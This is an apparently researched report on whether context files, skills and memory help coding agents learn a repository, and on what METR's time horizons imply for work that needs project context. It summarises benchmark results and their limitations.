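> - Put new columns at the end, because a customer's accounting software identifies columns by position.
> - Code that formats amounts belongs in `common/format`.

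Real files have similar contents. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) cites a survey of 2,303 context files in which developers mostly recorded build commands, implementation details and architecture. An agent could probably work out every line in the example except the one about columns, which has to come from someone who knows about the customer.

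According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session and can read AGENTS.md instead. Xu and Wu (2026) report in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that Claude Code puts the file's text in a message before the task, with a note that the model must follow these instructions exactly. The project's code arrives later, as the output of a file-reading tool. The model can still ignore the file, so a team that needs to block an action has to use a separate mechanism. Claude Code can also draft the file by analyzing the codebase, and Anthropic advises users to add "instructions Claude wouldn't discover on its own".

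A skill is a folder of instructions that an agent loads on demand. Under the Agent Skills standard, the agent starts with only the name and a short description of each skill, and loads the full text when a task matches the description. *Harness Engineering: Anatomy, Architecture, and Evolution of Coding Agents* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven systems, found that some agents similarly load a subfolder's context file only when they open a file under that subfolder.

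An always-loaded file takes up room in the context window even when it is irrelevant. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains that a skill takes up little room until the agent needs it, but that the model has to recognize that it is relevant. If the rule about columns were in a skill described as "accounting integrations", an agent adding a currency column might never open it.

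### A large test on real issues

In February 2026, more than 60,000 public repositories had a context file. That month, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reported a large test of whether the files work. Existing benchmarks did not include repositories with context files written by their developers, so the researchers built CTXBENCH, which has 138 tasks, both bug fixes and new features, from 12 little-known Python repositories. The developers' files average 641 words.

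The tasks come from accepted pull requests, many of which had vague descriptions or no tests. An AI agent that could see the accepted solution therefore wrote a precise description and new tests for each task, and the researchers checked them by hand.

Four agents attempted each task under three conditions: with no context file, with one that a model had generated using the agent maker's recommended command, and with the one the developers wrote. They also attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose popular projects had no developer-written context files. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the agent's code passed all the tests.

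| Tasks | Context file | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Codex, GPT-5.2 | Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | None | 59.9 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 31.1 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Generated | 58.7 | 54.4 | 47.6 | 32.4 |
| CTXBENCH | None | 73.2 | 65.2 | 54.3 | 45.7 |
| CTXBENCH | Generated | 65.2 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 47.1 |
| CTXBENCH | Developers' | 70.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 53.6 |

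On CTXBENCH, agents' average success rate was 59.6% without an instruction file, 57.8% with generated files and 62.0% with developers' files. Neither kind of file made a significant difference compared with no file, but developers' files did significantly better than generated ones (*p* = 0.038).

Developers' files may still have an effect. Their gain of 2.4 points has a *p*-value of 0.21, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of roughly 1 point to a gain of roughly 6. The gain amounts to 13 extra successes in 552 attempts, and 11 of those came from Qwen3-30B, the weakest model. Stronger models may benefit less from the file, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

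Generated files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. The largest increase was only 21 cents a task, which would buy about five seconds of a developer's time at the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial. A file that saves a reviewer even one comment would therefore probably cover its cost.

The agents followed the context files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. Most generated context files included an overview of the codebase, but these overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

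One reason may be that these files repeated existing documentation. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the rest of the documentation from the CTXBENCH repositories, generated files improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. They left Claude Code out of this test to save money.

The precise task descriptions may also have left less for a context file to add. When the researchers rewrote SWE-bench tasks in the same way, GPT-5.2's success rate without a context file rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, a much larger effect than any context file had on that model. An agent that could see the solution wrote the descriptions, so some may have included project context that a developer's file would otherwise have supplied.

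### A smaller experiment with two agents

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The agents worked with no context file, with the whole file in the prompt, or with wiki pages they could open when needed. The 17 tasks, of which Claude attempted 15, came from three Python repositories: pdm (a package manager), firebase-admin-python (a library for a cloud service) and opshin (a compiler). Their context files ranged from 248 to 1,236 words. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times under each condition, for 288 scored runs in total.

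| Condition | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No context file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

An ordinary significance test can miss a real difference if the sample is small, so Khatri also used equivalence tests, which check whether the plausible range for a difference lies within a chosen margin. The differences between conditions were within 10 percentage points for Claude and 15 for Codex.

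Those bounds are weaker evidence than they look. Most tasks either always passed or always failed under all three conditions. This narrows the plausible range but shows little about tasks that a context file could affect. In Khatri's simulation, an experiment of this size detected a true 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and detecting a 10-point effect reliably took 120 to 200 tasks, so Khatri does not present the equivalence result as well powered. The third condition also changed the length of the text as well as how the agent received it. For two of the repositories, the wiki pages were about 10 and 18 times as long as the context file.

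The files sometimes changed how an agent worked. The opshin file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that file in the prompt, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished in 34 minutes instead of 45. This result comes from five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving.

Khatri also examined attempts that had nearly passed and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the repository. Some cases clearly fit that conclusion, such as an optimization that the agent built in full but with a bug. In a less clear case, the accepted solution refreshed login tokens in advance, while the agent's code waited for a failure and then retried. A maintainer could have recorded that preference in one line, so a better instruction file might have helped, although the existing one did not. Khatri leaves open whether files written for specific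 tasks would do better.

### Meta's files for its own pipeline

In April 2026, Meta described how it had recorded unwritten knowledge about the data-processing pipeline whose "deprecated" values nobody may delete. It divided the work into more than 50 specialized agent tasks. Some agents mapped the code. Others read every file and answered five questions about each module: what it configures, how people usually change it, what causes builds to fail, what depends on it, and what knowledge is buried in its comments. Other agents used the answers to write context files, then criticized and corrected those files.

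This produced 59 files, each 25 to 35 lines long (about 1,000 tokens). Each file contains commands to copy, the three to five most important code files, non-obvious patterns, and references to related files. Agents load a file only when it is relevant, and automated jobs check the files for outdated references every few weeks.

In tests on six tasks, agents with the files used about 40% fewer tool calls and tokens. Meta also says that guidance on complex workflows now takes about 30 minutes, instead of about two days of research and consultation.

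Meta is reporting on its own project and calls the tests preliminary. It does not report how it chose the six tasks or how often the agents completed them correctly. Other AI agents gave the files their quality scores, which rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5. At least one figure also seems to be wrong. Meta says all 59 files together take up less than 0.1% of a modern model's context window, but at 1,000 tokens each, a single file would fill 0.1% of a million-token window and all 59 would fill about 6%.

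Instruction files may still save agents some effort. Shepard and Albrecht cite a study by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files cut agents' running time by 28.6% on small, focused pull requests. But on CTXBENCH, agents took three or four more steps per task when they had a file. Poorer documentation at Meta seems the better explanation for the difference between its results and CTXBENCH's, since only about 5% of Meta's modules had any guidance for agents beforehand. Codebase size is unlikely to explain it, because the CTXBENCH repositories average more than 3,300 files, not far short of Meta's pipeline.

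### Were the benchmark projects too familiar?

Meta discounts the academic finding that generated context files reduce success. It argues that the researchers used projects such as Django and matplotlib, which models already know from training, so a context file would be "redundant noise". The objection applies to SWE-bench Lite, but Meta overlooks CTXBENCH, whose 12 repositories are recent and little known. With generated files, average success fell by 1.8 points on CTXBENCH and 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite, and neither drop is statistically significant.

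Gloaguen and colleagues also compared CTXBENCH tasks from before and after each model's training cutoff and found no consistent difference in the effect of context files. Khatri excluded all SWE-bench repositories and still found no benefit. However, the two studies are not fully independent, since both used opshin.

Guidance can also help on famous projects. Shepard and Albrecht had a model write guidance for the repositories in SWE-bench Verified, including Django and matplotlib, then test it on invented bugs and add rules wherever the attempts failed. A small open model solved 25.5% of the real issues without guidance, 28.3% with the first version and 33.0% with the refined one. It solved more issues because it produced usable changes more often; the share of those changes that were correct stayed at about 59%. The researchers limited the model to a small context window of 16,000 tokens,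 so a stronger agent might gain less.

A narrower version of Meta's objection still holds. The experiments used only public repositories written mainly in Python, so the models probably knew many of the tools and conventions even if they had never seen the projects themselves. In a company's private code, important facts may be missing from both the training data and the documentation.

### Facts that an agent would not find

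*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case by asking models to update code from one version of an invented software library to the next. The models had no tools and could not open files. In 154 attempts without the rules for the new version, they met none of the 12 requirements. When the prompt contained the rules and the old code, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine of the 12.

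Few tasks in a real repository resemble this one, because agents can look up most of what they need. A task that depends on the rule about the customer's accounting software does resemble it if nothing in the repository mentions that rule. In that case, one line stating the rule in a context file could help more than pages of overview.

Public skills rarely contain facts of this kind. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 of them on tasks designed around what each skill teaches. Average scores rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%, and 92 skills had no statistically significant effect. The most useful skill raised scores from 59.6% to 77.3% by leading agents to use a configuration library that the requirements called for. Without the skill, agents wrote their own code in half the runs. The most harmful skill lowered scores by 17 points because agents copied its templates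 even where they contradicted the task.

A company's internal skills could contain much more that a model doesn't already know. Yahoo has built 87, and Bakal reports that 67 engineers who answered a survey estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. Engineers can misjudge such savings badly, as METR's first trial showed, and the survey did not measure whether agents completed more tasks.

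Meta's facts are an intermediate case, because agents extracted them from code that other agents could also read. A context file, like the notes that PRAXIS draws from a codebase in advance, can help even if all its information is already in the code, as long as it brings together facts that an agent would be unlikely to find in time.

Brevity probably explains little of Meta's result, though Meta gives it some of the credit. Meta's files of 1,000 tokens are about as long as the developers' files in CTXBENCH, where length had no clear relation to success. Mohammadi and colleagues found that models used a fact as reliably when it was 128,000 characters from the edit as when it was next to it. But extra text does harm some models. Yang (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, found that 31 public skills for web development reduced success by 1.3% to 4.2%, depending on the model. For some models, irrelevant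 text of the same length was enough to cause most of that loss.

### When the file is out of date

Outdated context files are common. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a check of 356 repositories, 23.0% of which had context files referring to code that no longer existed. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a sample of company repositories, teams had never modified 73.8% of their AI configuration files after adding them.

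The harm from a wrong instruction depends on whether the agent can notice the mistake. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three lines from real instruction files that pointed to folders the projects had since moved. Agents fixed the bug in nearly every one of 732 runs, whether the line was outdated, corrected or missing. With an outdated test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected one, an increase of a third. In 19 of its 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. The agents worked around the problem but never corrected the file, so the next agent would meet the same problem.

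An outdated convention in an instruction file produces no error, and agents tend to follow it. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the file asked for one convention and all the code used another. Claude Code and Codex, running models from this autumn, followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those. Xu and Wu attribute the agents' tendency to follow the file to training models to prioritize instructions over tool output, which protects them from malicious text hidden in files and web pages.

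Adding a sentence to the user's own instructions that gave existing code priority over documentation raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. But in all 40 projects, the instruction file was the outdated source. Where the file is up to date and the team is abandoning an old convention, the same sentence would lead agents to copy the old convention. Someone still has to keep the file current. The software in *Codified Context* (2026) makes this easier by warning the agent at the start of a session if code has changed and the matching document has not.

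### What tests do not measure

Both main experiments counted a task as a success if the code passed its tests, but many lines in a context file cover things that tests do not check. In METR's review of 15 pull requests, most of the code that passed every test still had poor documentation or formatting errors. A context file that helped an agent avoid both problems would not have changed its score on CTXBENCH.

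Instruction files have a much clearer effect on conventions. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a series of small tasks in which one way of writing the code was better, such as storing money in whole cents. Agents used the better form every time when a written standard asked for it, 33% of the time when they had only existing code to imitate, and never when the standard asked for the worse form. An incorrect file therefore did more harm than having none.

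Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked for such effects in open-source projects that had started using agents. Code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 53% in projects without AI configuration files and by 27% in projects with them. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 24% and 14%, respectively. The projects with files were also more popular and more active, and may simply have had stricter reviewers or used better models. Some may have added their files only after they began using agents. The researchers therefore treat the result as a hypothesis to test.

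A written rule also does not guarantee acceptable code. Even strong models often fell short on FrontierCode when the prompt included each project's guidelines. None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would have maintainers review pull requests that the same agent wrote with and without a context file, without knowing which were which.

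## Can an agent learn a project over time, as an employee does?

Someone has to write a context file and keep it up to date. Employees pick up much of the same knowledge by doing their jobs and having colleagues correct them. Some agents now keep records of their own work to build up this knowledge. In experiments from 2026, this kind of memory raised the success rate by at most about 7 percentage points, on tasks the agent usually failed without it. Often it made no clear difference, and sometimes it made agents fail at tasks they could otherwise do.

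### Four ways to keep what an agent learns

Suppose a reviewer sends back an agent's change to the invoice export because a customer's software needs any new columns to come at the end. The simplest way to keep this lesson is to leave the full record of the task in the context window, so that the model reads it again during the next task. No detail is lost, but the window soon fills up. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the record of a single coding task often runs to 32,000 tokens or more. At that length, a window of a million tokens holds about 30 records. The model also has to process the whole history at every step. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* says context windows are growing 30-fold a year but are still too short for much learning of this kind.

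A second option is to store past work outside the window and search it. In *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), software summarizes each finished task, including the solution, the reasons for it and whether it worked. It converts each summary and the description of the next task into lists of numbers, then adds the summaries whose numbers are closest to the task's to the prompt. A company could treat its tickets and chat messages similarly. Each search takes little compute, but somebody has to maintain the index and decide who may search what, since an agent that can read private messages may repeat them in a pull request that everyone can see. Search can also miss a lesson whose wording does not resemble the new task. For example, a request to show tax rates in the export may not bring up a discussion of one customer's accounting software. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution*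 (2026) reduces this problem by linking past pull requests that share code or refer to each other, so that finding one leads to the others.

The agent can also write notes for itself. In *Enhancing Software Engineering Through Closed-Loop Memory Optimization* (2026), a model reviews the record of each task and rewrites a file called Memory.md, which the agent receives at the start of the next task. This takes an extra model call per task and a little room in the context window. The invoice lesson would fit on one line, but the model might write the wrong lesson. "Always put new columns at the end" is a good rule for this file and may be a bad one for a report whose layout is fixed by law. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes this problem in an agent that kept notes while playing puzzle games. The agent eventually corrected beliefs that were simply false,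 so the beliefs that did the most harm were true of one level and false of the next. *Learning to Commit* (2026) warns that agents tend to build on their own mistakes when they learn by reflecting on their work without expert supervision. It draws its memory from a project's past changes instead.

The fourth way is to train the model further on the project. Shen and colleagues have a larger "teacher" model make a change to a repository, starting from a randomly chosen function, and write a description of that change. The teacher then tries to make the same change again from the description alone. They train a smaller model on the records of both attempts. This changes the smaller model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so what it learns takes up no room in the context window at the next task. About 8,000 records are enough for one repository, at a total cost of around $1,300.

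Training can make a model forget other skills. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026), training on raw code changes lowered a model's score on HumanEval, a test of basic programming, from 54.1% to 47.6%. Training on cleaner data raised it to 59.8%, so the loss is avoidable. Confidential data is a harder problem. In experiments reported in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, training left recoverable information in a model's weights, and deleting a fact from the weights is not as simple as deleting a line from a notes file.

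### How current agents store memory

Most coding agents that keep a memory use plain text files. *Harness Engineering: Anatomy, Architecture, and Evolution of Coding Agents* (Barbaste et al.) compares the source code of eleven agents and finds that their memories differ mainly in who writes them and who checks them.

- **Codex** works in the background. It extracts lessons from recent sessions and removes passwords and other secrets. A second agent without network access then merges the lessons into files, which Codex draws on in later sessions.
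- **Gemini CLI**, Google's coding agent, also extracts lessons from finished sessions, but puts them in an inbox for the user to review.
- **Claude Code** keeps a folder of facts for each project, and **OpenHands** tells the model to write lasting facts into AGENTS.md.
- **Hermes**, an open-source agent, limits its notes to two files of 2,200 and 1,375 characters and finds old conversations by keyword.

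None of the eleven relies mainly on the numerical search that *SWE-Bench-CL* uses. Two of them, Pi and mini-SWE-agent, are designed to keep only records of their sessions.

Gemini CLI's inbox guards against wrong lessons, but it takes time from the people who know the project. Codex doesn't take their time, but a wrong lesson can reach later sessions without anyone having read it. Agents may then act on it, because they tend to follow written instructions even when the code contradicts them, as Xu and Wu found with outdated context files.

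### Tests on successive tasks in one repository

*MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to an employee's situation. It matched each of 344 issues from SWE-bench Verified with earlier pull requests from the same repository, leaving out any that gave away the solution. Engineers labeled each of these earlier tasks as related or unrelated to the target issue. The agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked through the earlier tasks in order while a memory system recorded what it did. It then attempted the target issue three times with a fixed copy of that memory.

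The researchers also stopped the agent from looking up the published fixes. With open web access and no memory, it solved 93% of the issues, compared with 73% under the restriction.

The researchers then tested memory on the 133 issues the agent had usually failed and on 50 of the 211 it had usually solved. Issues chosen because of past failures tend to go better on another try even without memory, so they measured success without memory again in new runs.

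| Memory | Earlier tasks | Issues usually failed | Issues usually solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.3% | 94.0% |
| Average of five memory systems | Related only | 39.9% | 94.9% |
| Average of five memory systems | Related and unrelated | 38.8% | 93.5% |
| Claude-Mem, the best system | Longer history | 42.6% | 96.7% |
| Full records in the context window | Longer history | 39.6% | 90.0% |

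Weighting the two groups by their share of the 344 issues gives an average gain of about 2 points when all the earlier tasks are related and 1 point when some are not. A real repository's history mixes related and unrelated tasks, so a team using a typical system would probably see a gain closer to 1 point.

Memory helped the agent choose which lines to change, but the agent found the right files about as well without it. The finding about files is a little surprising, since human newcomers spend much of their time learning where things are, but agents can search code quickly.

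The five memory systems saved the agent little or no effort on the harder issues. It needed between 166 and 190 steps with them, compared with 185 without memory. Full records of earlier tasks cut steps by about a third over both groups of issues, apparently because they contain failed attempts and test results that summaries leave out. But with full records, the model had to process about five times as much text on the harder issues. A saving of a third is also far smaller than the advantage of METR's maintainers, who needed about a tenth of the contractors' time. This comparison is rough because it sets steps against time and the model had probably seen these well-known projects in training.

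Chen and colleagues traced 115 failures to memory, all on issues that the agent had solved in every run without memory. Most often, the agent applied an old solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage. Sometimes it stuck to a remembered approach despite evidence against it.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) found little benefit from memory even under conditions that favored it. In each of its 111 tasks, drawn from 90 repositories, a short lesson from earlier work had helped a reference model. Five other models given the same lessons gained 0, 1.1, 2.4, 3.6 and 4.5 percentage points, and the plausible range for each gain includes zero. Irrelevant everyday sentences slightly lowered success in the three models that received them, so extra text alone did not produce the gains. When four existing memory systems extracted and selected the lessons themselves, 11 of 12 combinations of system and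 model did no better than the model without memory.

The systems usually found relevant history but supplied it in a form that was hard to use. One task concerned a bug in aiohttp, a Python networking library. The useful lesson was five lines long and named the right file, but one memory system supplied 334 lines about another issue, which led the model to the wrong file. The model solved the task in all four runs without memory and in none of the four runs with that system.

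In 64 cases, the same text helped one model and hurt another. In 61 of those, the model it helped was the one that had done worse on the task without memory. Stronger models may therefore benefit less from such lessons. Neither benchmark tested a leading Claude or GPT model.

Other evidence is also mixed. According to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a system called CTIM-Rover did no better with memories from earlier tasks than without them, and its developers suspected that the memories distracted it. A memory built from a repository's past commits did help an agent locate the relevant code, though mainly in a study of one repository.

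These benchmarks probably understate what memory could do inside a company. Human annotators checked that every issue in SWE-bench Verified was solvable, so few should depend on a fact that nobody could work out from the issue and the code, like the column rule. The agents also learned from their own attempts, without a maintainer's comments. A reviewer's corrections may be the most useful thing for an agent to remember. The survey mentions one report from real use in which corrections persisted between sessions, but the report covered few sessions and had no control group.

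### Do the gains carry over to new kinds of task?

Unlike an employee, an agent can forget how to do one kind of task after practicing another. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (Zhao, Zhang and Li, 2026) used two methods that let an agent learn by rewriting its own instructions, tools and control logic, while the model's weights stay the same. On a sample of 50 bug-fixing issues, one method raised success from 82% to 94%. After the agent practiced adding features, it solved only 32% of the same issues. After practice at writing tests, agents improved by either method solved almost none of them.

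Checks that the agent had added for the new kind of task accounted for 87% of the failures that Zhao and colleagues examined. While learning to write tests, for example, the agent might start rejecting any submission that contains something other than tests, which rules out a bug fix. The result is extreme because each round of practice rewarded only the current kind of task. The 94% is also inflated, since the agent had practiced on the same 50 issues.

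Keeping separate memories for different kinds of work seems to help. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) ran 27 sequences of code-repair tasks. Storing lessons separately for each family of tasks improved average performance by 0.063 over one shared memory and by 0.055 over a memory that never changed, so the shared memory did slightly worse than the unchanging one. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), which moved memories between six coding benchmarks, found that general insights worked better than more detailed records.

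General insights are also what a capable model is most likely to know already. In a company, it is more valuable to carry over facts about the project from one task to another. For example, someone who learns the column rule while fixing a bug will remember it when redesigning the export. None of these three studies isolates that kind of transfer.

### The Skyline project

Anthropic's *Onboarding Claude Code like a new developer* (2026) describes how a person managed an agent's memory on Skyline, an open-source program for analyzing proteins. It is a vendor's account of its own product, with no control group. Skyline has more than 700,000 lines of code, written over 17 years by a small university team whose members often leave. Its principal developer, Brendan MacLean, first described problems to Claude in a browser chat and copied the files it wrote back into the project, but every session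 started from scratch. He then decided to treat Claude Code like a trainee, explaining enough for one limited project to succeed and using that project to improve the written context for the next.

MacLean keeps this context in a separate repository so it applies to every version of the code. A CLAUDE.md file covers the set-up and points to the documentation. Skills contain more specialized guidance and refer to central documents, so nobody has to maintain several copies. One skill requires the agent to find the root cause of a bug before trying a fix, because MacLean had seen it guess and test instead.

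A year-long project to build a panel that shows all the files connected with a document had stalled when its developer left. MacLean finished the panel with Claude Code in two weeks, and says the lab has typically discarded work left in that state.

It is unclear from this example how much the written context contributed, because MacLean knew the codebase very well, the previous developer may have done much of the work, and nobody attempted the job without the context repository. MacLean is also an official ambassador for Claude, and Anthropic discloses that its co-founder Dario Amodei once belonged to the lab. In another example, MacLean took less than a day to add features to a module he had not worked on for three years. But a developer who knew the underlying platform had first used Claude Code to write set-up instructions, so some of the missing knowledge came from an expert.

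MacLean says that Claude "can't learn without you recording 'context'". An employee would have remembered much of this context without anyone writing it down. But the files stay when people leave, which is useful in a lab with high turnover.

### Are notes and search enough?

Researchers disagree about whether text alone can give an agent what an employee learns on the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has called AI models' inability to keep learning a "huge huge problem" and predicted that the field will not solve it within a few years. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, the founders of Engram, say that the main obstacle is now models' understanding of new and changing contexts, and that their own models are "always training". They have a commercial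 interest in this view.

*Why Software Automation Is Hard*, an essay by a programmer with almost 15 years' experience, explains why notes might not be enough in a codebase. An experienced worker would have to write millions of words and would still leave out things they don't realize they know, such as which module has caused trouble whenever somebody changed it. People also usually remember such things when they need them, without having to search. According to the essay, larger context windows, access to all of a company's messages, or training on those messages might eventually solve the problem.

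Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic. He has suggested that what a model learns within its context window may be enough, a question he also discussed with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how this could work with long windows, good summaries and detailed documentation. In his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in reply to Patel that models already pick up subtle context very quickly and that hardly anyone has yet given them all the context of a job.

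The best evidence that an agent can learn a project through changes to its weights comes from Shen and colleagues. After training on Django, their small model solved 52.2% of Django issues, compared with 51.2% for its much larger teacher. It also did slightly better than the teacher on Sympy, a mathematics library, but scored 37.1% on Sphinx, where the teacher scored 43.5%. The two small leads could be chance. More convincingly, 8,000 Django examples were enough to match the teacher, while 16,000 examples from other projects were not. The model therefore seems to have learned something specific to Django.

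Even this evidence has a weakness, because the training examples came from five versions of each repository, spread over the whole period of the test issues. The examples did not include the issues or solutions themselves, but the later versions would normally contain the corrected code for earlier issues. The trained models also performed worse than Devstral-Small-2, a model of similar size, when both had context windows twice as large. Shen and colleagues attribute this to training only on shorter texts.

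*Key-Augmented Neural Triggers for Knowledge Sharing* (2025) also supports training a model on the repository. Annotators preferred the trained model's answers about the repository more than 60% of the time, compared with 21% for a model that searched it. But answering questions about code is easier than making acceptable changes to it.

The case for notes is stronger for knowledge that people can put into words. Models could follow most of the rules of a library invented by Mohammadi and colleagues without any training on it. But a note helps only if somebody records the fact and the agent receives it at the right time. *VibeMemBench* suggests that current memory systems often fail at this step. Better software could improve it without changing the model's weights.

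Training might have an advantage with tacit knowledge. A model trained on years of review comments might absorb some of a reviewer's judgment, much as Polanyi's doctors learned diagnosis through practice. Shen and colleagues did not test this. Their examples came from the code, which can show how Django works but not which changes its maintainers would reject.

Training also ties the knowledge to one model. A company that moves to a newer model has to repeat the training, and the makers of the strongest models generally do not release their weights. Notes are easier to move between models. The lessons in *VibeMemBench* came from one model's work, and all five models that later received them needed fewer steps.

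## What do measured time horizons say about work that needs context?

An agent that remembers nothing about a project is in much the same position as a contractor on the first day. METR's time horizons, which many forecasts of AI progress rely on, compare agents with people in roughly that position. In November 2026, the longest horizon reached 27 hours. An employee who knows the codebase well might finish a 27-hour task in a fraction of that time, so the figure does not mean an agent can take over 27 hours of that employee's work.

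### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people by paying skilled professionals to attempt it as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the suite of 228 tasks that METR introduced in January. People typically made about four attempts at each task, but for 29% of the tasks METR had too few valid times and used an expert's figure instead.

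Each agent then attempts every task six times, and software scores the results. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, *p*, from the human time, *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

The fraction on the left is the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are even and the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = *α*/*β*. This value of *t* is the time horizon.

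Epoch AI gives an example from early 2025, when the best model had a time horizon of about an hour at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Those success rates are odds of 1 to 1 and 4 to 1, so a task a quarter as long had four times the odds of success. On a curve that fits both figures, the odds are 60/*t*, with *t* in minutes. The model would then have a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task, and a 99% chance only on a task of less than a minute. In a note on the method's limits, METR says that measuring the 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths.

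The horizon describes a task's difficulty, not the time the agent spends on it, which is usually much shorter. An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

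### Why the tasks need so little context

METR makes its tasks self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both people and agents. A task that depends on project context would also have no single human completion time. The same issue can take an insider five minutes and an outsider more than an hour, so a model's success on it could count towards a very short horizon or a fairly long one, depending on whose time is used. If the instructions contain everything a skilled person needs, it matters less who is timed.

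METR's task suite leaves out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. For its original paper, METR listed 16 features that make real tasks "messy", such as a changing environment or results that software cannot score. The suite's longer tasks had 3.2 of these features on average and never more than 8, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. METR also points out that AI companies can train models on any task that software can score. A benchmark made of such tasks is therefore hard to build without overestimating how well models do on real work.

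METR says to think of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, not what someone who already knows the project could do. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day. METR adds that its human times are probably too long even as estimates for experts, because professionals who do equivalent work every day have more context than the people it hires.

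### The November 2026 figures

By the spring, METR's task suite had become too easy for the best models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

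It has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. Between 2019 and 2025, they doubled about every seven months. The paper also reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

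Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March thought that was far too low. The November figure is close to the January forecast, but METR measured it on harder tasks, so it does not show that the forecast was right.

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results with different assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the new figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. A March note by METR (2026) suggests that correcting errors in the human times might cut the longest horizons by about 30%, though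 METR could not rule out no reduction or one of 60%. Both analyses used the older suite. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

The models did worse on tasks that need judgment and give little quick feedback. When METR asked them to design new evaluations that its researchers could use, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where models a year ago were clearly below it.

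One explanation is that developers can train models most easily on tasks where software can check the answer immediately. Missing context may also have contributed to the poor evaluation designs, because whether METR finds a new evaluation useful presumably depends on what it already has, what it has tried and which questions its staff are working on. A skilled outsider might fail for the same reason, but the published accounts do not make that comparison.

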